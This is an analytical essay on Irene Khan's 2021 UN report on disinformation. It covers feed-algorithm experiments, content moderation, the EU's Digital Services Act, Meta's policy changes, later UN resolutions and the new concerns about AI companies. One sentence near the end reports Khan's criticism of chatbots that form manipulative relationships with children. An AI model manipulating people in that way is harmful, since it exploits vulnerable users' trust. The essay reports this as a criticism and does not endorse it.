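Khan gives little evidence that platforms push people towards extremes. She writes in paragraph 66 that algorithms, targeted advertising and data harvesting are "largely credited" with driving users towards "extremist" content and conspiracy theories, and she cites a submission from Vodafone, a telecoms company. She is reporting what people believe, without saying whether it is true. A 2021 chapter published by the OECD uses similar wording but states the claim as fact.

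The claim is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 22, where Khan accepts that disinformation reaches few people. One of her sources there, the Reuters Institute's *How to respond to disinformation while protecting free speech*, reports that identified "fake news" made up about 0.15 per cent of Americans' daily media diet. Before the 2016 election, three in four Americans visited no identified fake-news site, and most visits came from the 10 per cent of people with the most conservative online news diets. Many of these readers were partisans looking for such material, so algorithms may not have led them to it. However, the figures cover only sites researchers had already identified, and they miss false posts by politicians or friends. A falsehood that reaches few people can still do great harm if those few act on it.

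During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. The chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources, the opposite of what Khan's account predicts. In a related experiment, showing people less content from like-minded sources did not reduce polarised or extremist attitudes, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025).

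These results are weaker evidence against Khan than they look. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that recommendations may already have shaped whom people follow, and that a chronological feed still includes posts that friends found through the algorithm and reshared. In chronological Twitter feeds from February 2023, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) counted about 4,800 accounts that participants did not follow and 7,400 that they did. The unfollowed accounts appeared because retweets are shown under the original author's name.

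In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues therefore tested the effects of switching an algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, some had to change feeds and others did not. The table gives the difference between these two groups in percentage points.

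| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Neither change affected people's party loyalty or hostility to the other party.

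The content of the feeds may explain why. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. The posts it showed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. This could explain why switching an algorithm off does so little. But the people who started on the chronological feed (24 per cent of the total) had chosen it themselves, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

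The experiment is good evidence that ranking amplifies what people engage with and can shift some political opinions. It does not establish that ranking drives people to extremist content or conspiracy theories, because the researchers classified posts by political leaning and type of account and did not check whether they were true. They also did not test targeted advertising. The result is more helpful for the argument about freedom of opinion, because participants knew they were using an algorithmic feed but may not have known which views it favoured.

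Other researchers have changed the ranking itself. Gauthier and colleagues describe an experiment on X in which moving anti-democratic and hostile partisan posts up or down the feed affected how users felt about the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative ranking systems on Facebook, X and Reddit, and reports less polarisation without a loss of engagement. In a modelling study, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months. These findings complicate Khan's argument because they suggest that a platform might keep its advertising income and still run a less divisive feed, though not necessarily a more truthful one. The fault would then lie more in how companies design their ranking than in advertising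 itself.

### How platforms moderate posts

Khan found that companies scattered their rules across community standards, help pages and newsroom posts. They often did not explain what kind of harm would lead to a label or removal, or how likely that harm had to be. Companies then applied these vague rules using automated filters that did not account for context. Khan, citing Global Partners Digital (2021), wants people involved in decisions to remove posts, particularly where there is a risk of violence.

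Suppose a minister suggests that sunshine cures a new virus, and a comedian posts: "Health ministry confirms two hours in a deckchair cures the virus. Hospitals to close on Monday." A filter flags the post because, in the thousands of earlier posts it was trained on, a false cure beside the name of a health ministry usually meant disinformation. Readers who heard the minister know the post is a joke, but the filter has only the text, which is literally false. The post is not disinformation under Khan's definition because the comedian does not intend serious harm, but the filter cannot reliably infer her intention from two sentences.

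The comedian can probably appeal if the platform deletes her post, but Khan found no sign of a way to appeal against a label or demotion. After a demotion, the comedian may never learn why her audience shrank. Demoting a post for its content penalises the speaker, which is different from never having recommended the post to strangers. An appeal may therefore be needed even if, as Donovan and colleagues argue, nobody has a right to amplification.

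Even an accurate filter would wrongly flag many innocent posts, because disinformation is rare. Suppose that 0.15 per cent of posts are disinformation, to borrow the figure for Americans' media diet, and that a filter catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Out of a million posts, the filter would catch 1,350 of the 1,500 that are disinformation, but it would also flag 9,985 innocent posts, so nearly nine in ten flagged posts would be innocent. A language model that was better at recognizing jokes might reduce the false alarms to one in a thousand innocent posts, but it would still flag about 1,000 of them along with the 1,350 disinformation posts.

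Real error rates are harder to find. In 2022 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly described automated filters as "neither reliable nor effective". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in January 2025 that one or two in ten of the company's removals might be mistakes, but his estimate covers every kind of content. Khan, drawing on APC's *Disinformation and Freedom of Expression* (2021), had asked for more information on how accurate companies' AI systems were. She also found that companies published nothing on how many posts they labelled, how many people saw or shared disinformation, or how many users appealed. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether moderation reduces the reach of falsehoods or mostly removes satire.

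Platforms also appear to serve users worse outside the United States and Europe. American voters had special election information centres and advertisement libraries, while platforms seem to have invested less in most other countries. Within the United States, Spanish-language resources received less funding than English ones. Privacy International cites Facebook's decision to let users opt out of political advertisements months before the 2020 US election as an example of exclusive treatment. Khan says that companies invest too little in understanding what feeds disinformation in developing countries, citing only the Centre for Law and Democracy's *Submission to UN Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression* (2021). If she is right, moderators there are more likely to misread local jokes and miss local incitement.

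Governments can also pressure companies directly. In 2020 Vietnam took Facebook's local servers offline for seven weeks, and the company agreed to censor much more "anti-state" content. Facebook's restrictions on content in Vietnam then rose by 983 per cent, according to Amnesty International figures quoted by the Reuters Institute. Khan thinks companies could resist better if they based their rules on human rights standards, because they would be upholding principles that the governments themselves had accepted. Such rules would strengthen Facebook's argument but would not enable it to get its servers back online.

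### Whether companies have a legal duty

The report describes companies as "expected" to respect human rights in paragraph 63 but "obliged" to in paragraph 95. The difference partly determines what the comedian could do about a wrongful deletion. If companies are only expected to respect human rights, she has to rely on the platform's own appeals or on national law. Any claim under the Covenant would be against her state, which has a duty to stop businesses from interfering with her freedom of expression. If companies are obliged to, the platform itself breaks international law when it wrongly deletes her joke.

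Paragraph 63 is more accurate. Khan cites no treaty that binds companies directly, and the Guiding Principles are voluntary. Aswad also writes that companies are "expected" to respect rights, and the 1950 vote supports only a duty on governments to regulate private interference. Therefore, if Khan is right that hidden curation contravenes freedom of opinion, the states that allow it are failing to protect their people, but the platforms themselves are not breaching the Covenant.

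## What the report recommended and what has been done since

In paragraphs 88 to 105, Khan makes recommendations to states, companies and the Human Rights Council, without setting deadlines or an order of priority. Her recommendations to companies take effect only if companies choose to follow them or states turn them into law.

### What Khan asked for

Khan wants states to regulate how platforms work rather than the content of posts. For example, a rule would make a platform explain its ranking system, check whether the system spreads posts with false polling dates before elections, and offer an appeal to anyone whose post it removes, but would not tell the platform to delete the false posts. The regulator enforcing the rule should be independent, with powers limited by law.

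Khan also recommends that states pass strong data-protection laws, publish official data without waiting for requests, protect journalists, and teach media and digital literacy to people of all ages. In some developing countries, people depend on social media and messaging apps that their phone companies let them use without paying for data. Khan wants them to have access to the whole internet, which would also let them check what they read on those apps.

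Khan asks companies to review their business models, invest in local knowledge outside their main markets, and apply clear rules to politicians everywhere. She also wants states and companies to make fighting disinformation aimed at women a priority.

In paragraph 92, Khan calls data protection "key" to changing platforms' business model. A platform that is allowed to collect less data about its users can predict less accurately what will hold their attention, and its advertising space is worth less. But it can still learn a lot from what they do on its own pages. Khan does not discuss the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied for almost three years when she wrote. Facebook and YouTube were still selling targeted advertising in Europe at the time.

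Khan's most radical request is in paragraph 97, where she asks companies to let users opt in to advertising. If she meant all advertising, few people would opt in, and a platform that depends on advertising would need another source of income. In paragraph 68, she objects only to users seeing political advertisements by default, so she may have meant only those.

Some public bodies already do what Khan asks of states. *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age* (Khan, 2025) describes how the United Kingdom's election commission replies directly to posts with false information about voting procedures. South Africa's commission and a non-governmental organisation run a portal where people can report harmful posts. Independent experts assess the complaints, and the portal has a public archive and an appeal system. Such responses suit a false polling date well, because voters get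 the right date quickly and nobody has to prosecute the person who posted the wrong one.

States have done less well at protecting journalists. In the Council's June 2026 debate, Austria said that 186 journalists had reportedly been killed covering wars since 2022 and that about 85 per cent of the cases were unresolved, according to GICJ, a Geneva human rights organisation.

### The Digital Services Act

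In 2021 Khan thought the EU's draft Digital Services Act (DSA) could make a positive contribution because it focused on transparency and due process. She wanted the regulator to be independent, and she said the effect of the duties to assess and reduce risk would depend on how clearly and narrowly legislators drafted them. The law has applied to the largest platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) since 2023 and to the rest since 2024.

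| What Khan asked of companies | What the DSA requires |
|---|---|
| Assess how ranking affects human rights | Yearly risk assessments and independent audits for the largest platforms |
| Explain ranking and let users adjust it | Disclosure of the main criteria; the largest must offer a feed that does not use profiling |
| Show diverse viewpoints by default | No equivalent |
| Publish useful information about advertisers | A public repository from the largest platforms, showing who paid and the main targeting criteria |
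| Let users opt in to advertising | No general opt-in, but no advertisements based on profiling children or on sensitive data |
| Widen appeals | Free appeals against removals, demotions and suspensions |
| Make data available for research | Public data for eligible researchers, and internal data for those whom regulators approve |

If a platform in the EU demotes a comedian's joke about a virus cure, the comedian should therefore get reasons and a way to appeal. Khan could not find these protections anywhere in 2021. The European Commission had published its draft of the law four months before her report, so the overlap with her recommendations does not show that she influenced it.

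In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, its first fine under the DSA. It found that X sold blue "verified" badges without properly checking who the buyers were, kept an inadequate advertising repository and obstructed researchers' access to public data. Two of these three breaches concern measures Khan had asked for, and the Commission did not have to decide whether any post was true. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

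In 2026 the Commission looked more closely at how platforms are designed. In January it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok, which had produced sexualised images of real people, and extended an existing inquiry into X's recommendation system. In February it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and personalised recommendations were addictive and broke the DSA. Khan had complained of "addictive engagement" in 2021, and a final decision confirming the Commission's view would affect the business model much more than an advertising repository does.

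Critics object that the risk duties can put indirect pressure on lawful speech. The largest platforms must reduce risks to "civic discourse" and elections, and much of the speech that might endanger these is legal. Companies can be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover, which gives them a reason to hide too much, as the large fines under Germany's Network Enforcement Act did. A platform might demote every post alleging election fraud, whether or not it is true.

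Defenders of the DSA reply that it does not order platforms to remove lawful falsehoods. It treats harm to freedom of expression as a risk, and it requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions to users and let them appeal. In 2025 Khan called the law "a promising example of smart regulation, despite some limitations". Her example is TikTok. The Commission began investigating the company after Romanian courts annulled the 2024 presidential election over suspected foreign manipulation. Before the rerun, while the investigation was still under way, TikTok hired Romanian-language experts and improved how it detects and labels political accounts.

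These measures were sensible, but they show that a regulator can change a platform's conduct without issuing an order that anyone could challenge. The reply therefore works better for the transparency duties than for the risk duties. It would also be stronger if the enforcer, the Commission, met Khan's condition of independence. The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws, and it negotiates trade with the country where most of the platforms are based. Courts can review its decisions, but usually only after the platform has had to decide what to do.

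The EU has come closer to an opt-in for political advertising. Since October 2025, a separate regulation has required explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target political advertisements online. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Users no longer see those advertisements by default, as Khan wanted, but small parties and campaign groups have lost a cheap way to reach voters.

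### Meta's retreat and American pressure

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations rated posts and Meta labelled the false ones and showed them to fewer people. It replaced the programme with community notes, which are written by users and appear when people who usually disagree find them helpful. Twitter had launched a programme based on the same idea, Birdwatch, in January 2021, and Khan's first report listed it among the measures she called "generally positive". By 2025 she was citing concerns about whether community notes worked.

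Her better argument is that Meta skipped human rights due diligence before making the change. Meta's Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews some of its moderation decisions, found that this violated the company's own policy. The criticism holds even if fact-checking did little good or Meta was right that it had been removing too much, because an assessment could have tested Meta's claim and examined the change's possible effects in other countries. In 2021 Khan thought it too early to judge the Board. Her 2025 report relies on the Board's findings but also shows the Board's limits, since Meta rejected its advice to suspend the account of Cambodia's prime minister, who was threatening opponents with violence.

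Access to data has also worsened. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread. Its replacement was the Meta Content Library. Khan mistakenly names the Ad Library, which is Meta's archive of advertisements, but her complaint that journalists lost access is still fair. X raised the price of its data beyond what most researchers can pay. Khan exaggerates when she writes that X has "retreated totally" from content moderation, since she reports eleven paragraphs later that X took down posts at governments' request.

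Australia's government withdrew a misinformation bill in November 2024 because it lacked the votes in the Senate. The bill would have let the media regulator approve and enforce industry codes, and make its own standards if the codes failed. The regulator could not have ordered platforms to delete individual posts by ordinary users. But the bill defined misinformation as content that was verifiably false, misleading or deceptive and likely to contribute to serious harm, whatever the speaker intended. The bill therefore came much closer to regulating content than the DSA's transparency duties do, so its withdrawal was only partly a defeat by Khan's standard.

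The United States has pressured other countries over their platform rules. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations on American technology companies. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, the State Department barred five people from entering the country, accusing them of seeking to censor Americans. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner closely associated with the DSA, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. At a press conference in June 2026, recorded in OHCHR's *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, Khan said that freedom of expression had become a weapon in tariff wars. A government may reasonably object to foreign rules that affect its citizens' speech, but a tariff threat gives other countries a reason to drop even their good rules.

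### Who has used the report

The clearest example of another UN body using the report is the Secretary-General's 2022 report on countering disinformation, which discusses Khan's definition. Judges in recent rulings against false-news laws were applying their own constitutions, so the rulings alone do not show that her report influenced them.

The UN Human Rights Council's 2026 draft resolution *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (A/HRC/62/L.9) recalls Khan's reports on disinformation. Its footnote lists her 2022 report on armed conflict and her 2023 report on disinformation against women, but not the 2021 report. A 2024 draft resolution by the Council on freedom of expression also cites two of her later reports.

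Some of the wording in the 2026 resolution is nevertheless very close to hers. She asked companies to assess "the role of algorithms and ranking systems in amplifying disinformation", and the resolution uses the same phrase. It also repeats almost exactly her request that states proactively disclose official data "online and offline". The drafters may have taken this wording from her report, or from an earlier text that borrowed from it, but there is no citation to confirm this.

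Khan told companies to review their business models, but the Council's resolution only "invites" states to "encourage" companies to do so. The resolution also describes disinformation differently than Khan does, using wording from the Ukraine-led statement of 2021 that covers people who lie for gain.

The Council has moved closer to Khan's position on internet shutdowns. Its new resolution drops the word "arbitrarily" from the condemnation she cited in 2021, and it condemns shutdowns even "as a means of countering disinformation", though only in its preamble.

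Khan also asked the Council to consider regular consultations with states, companies and civil society. The resolution notes one half-day expert workshop, held in June 2025, a modest response four years after her report.

### From platforms to AI companies

Khan's 2025 report keeps the main legal positions of the 2021 report. It applies the same three-part test, repeats that falsehood alone does not justify restricting speech, and cites paragraph 36 of the 2021 report for the claim that manipulating people's thinking without their consent violates freedom of opinion.

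However, Khan changed the definition in a footnote to her 2025 report, without giving a reason. Disinformation is now "false or manipulated information that causes or is intended to cause harm". The harm no longer has to be serious, and intent is no longer necessary. If a neighbour innocently forwards a false polling date and someone misses the vote, the message counts as disinformation. The new wording also covers the junk-site owner if harm follows, but it loses the old definition's best feature, the distinction between liars and people who make honest mistakes.

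Her 2025 recommendations are more specific. She says platforms should run stress tests with national authorities before elections, publish governments' removal requests, and make influencers disclose payments from candidates. Platforms that have dropped fact-checkers should commission an independent assessment and publish it.

Khan's final report, presented to the Council in June 2026, is harsher about corporate power. She gave market dominance only half a sentence in 2021, but she now wants states to make breaking up monopolies a priority. She told reporters that a single digital company's revenue exceeds the GDP of 130 countries. The comparison is loose, because revenue counts all of a company's sales while GDP counts only the value added in a country.

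Smaller companies would have less power over governments but would not necessarily spread fewer falsehoods, since a small platform that sells advertising also needs to hold people's attention. Khan's proposals for interoperability and data portability, reported in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*, address the spread of falsehoods more directly. If users could move to another service and still reach their friends, they could easily leave a feed they disliked.

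She also praises existing alternatives, such as Mastodon, a decentralised network, and Cinemata, a non-profit video site in the Asia-Pacific region. Cinemata carries no advertising, and people choose what it features, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Cinemata named in UN Special Rapporteur's final report on freedom of expression*. It hosts about 7,200 films, while the largest platform Khan mentions has 3 billion monthly users. Such sites show that platforms can be run differently, but not yet that they can compete with the largest ones.

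The biggest addition since 2021 is AI. The 2021 report mentions deepfakes once, in a list of new ways to distort reality, and otherwise treats AI mainly as a tool for moderating posts. In 2025 Khan wrote that generative AI had interfered in the 2024 elections less than people expected, but called it an emerging concern. A year later she told the Council that AI had "run amok". She now criticises AI companies as well as platforms, citing search summaries that take readers away from news sites, chatbots that form manipulative relationships with children, and companies that both generate content and control the platform that distributes it.

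Many of her 2021 recommendations fit AI companies badly. If a chatbot tells a voter the wrong election date, there is no post to label or demote and no author to appeal. The answer is also not disinformation under the 2021 definition, because nobody meant to cause harm. Opt-in advertising would make no difference if the voter pays for a subscription. Human rights due diligence still applies, because the company could test how its chatbot answers questions about voting before an election and correct the mistakes. Khan's emphasis in 2026 on legally requiring this due diligence is therefore a better guide for AI companies than most of her detailed advice to platforms.

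Governments disagreed about the 2026 report. Germany, speaking for the EU, cited the DSA and the EU's AI Act as examples of good regulation, GICJ reports. India said the report showed persistent biases and that states needed tools against online harm, while China rejected its findings on Hong Kong. Türkiye and Russia both repeated Khan's warning about states and technology companies joining forces, but applied it to other countries. Khan had criticised both governments' speech laws in 2021, and their statements show that a government can support her criticism of companies without accepting her criticism of states.

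The Council adopted resolution L.9 by consensus on 6 July 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda. It calls for a comprehensive study by the UN human rights office of how people use AI to spread disinformation, covering synthetic media, automated systems, coordinated campaigns, foreign interference and possible safeguards. The office must consult the Special Rapporteur, who is now Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Submission on the Strategic Priorities of the UN Special Rapporteur*). A second resolution calls for a separate study of threats to freedom of expression, including the misuse of AI, Media Rights Agenda reports.

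Both studies are due at the Council's 67th session. The Council normally meets three times a year, so the session should be in early 2028, nearly seven years after Khan's first report.
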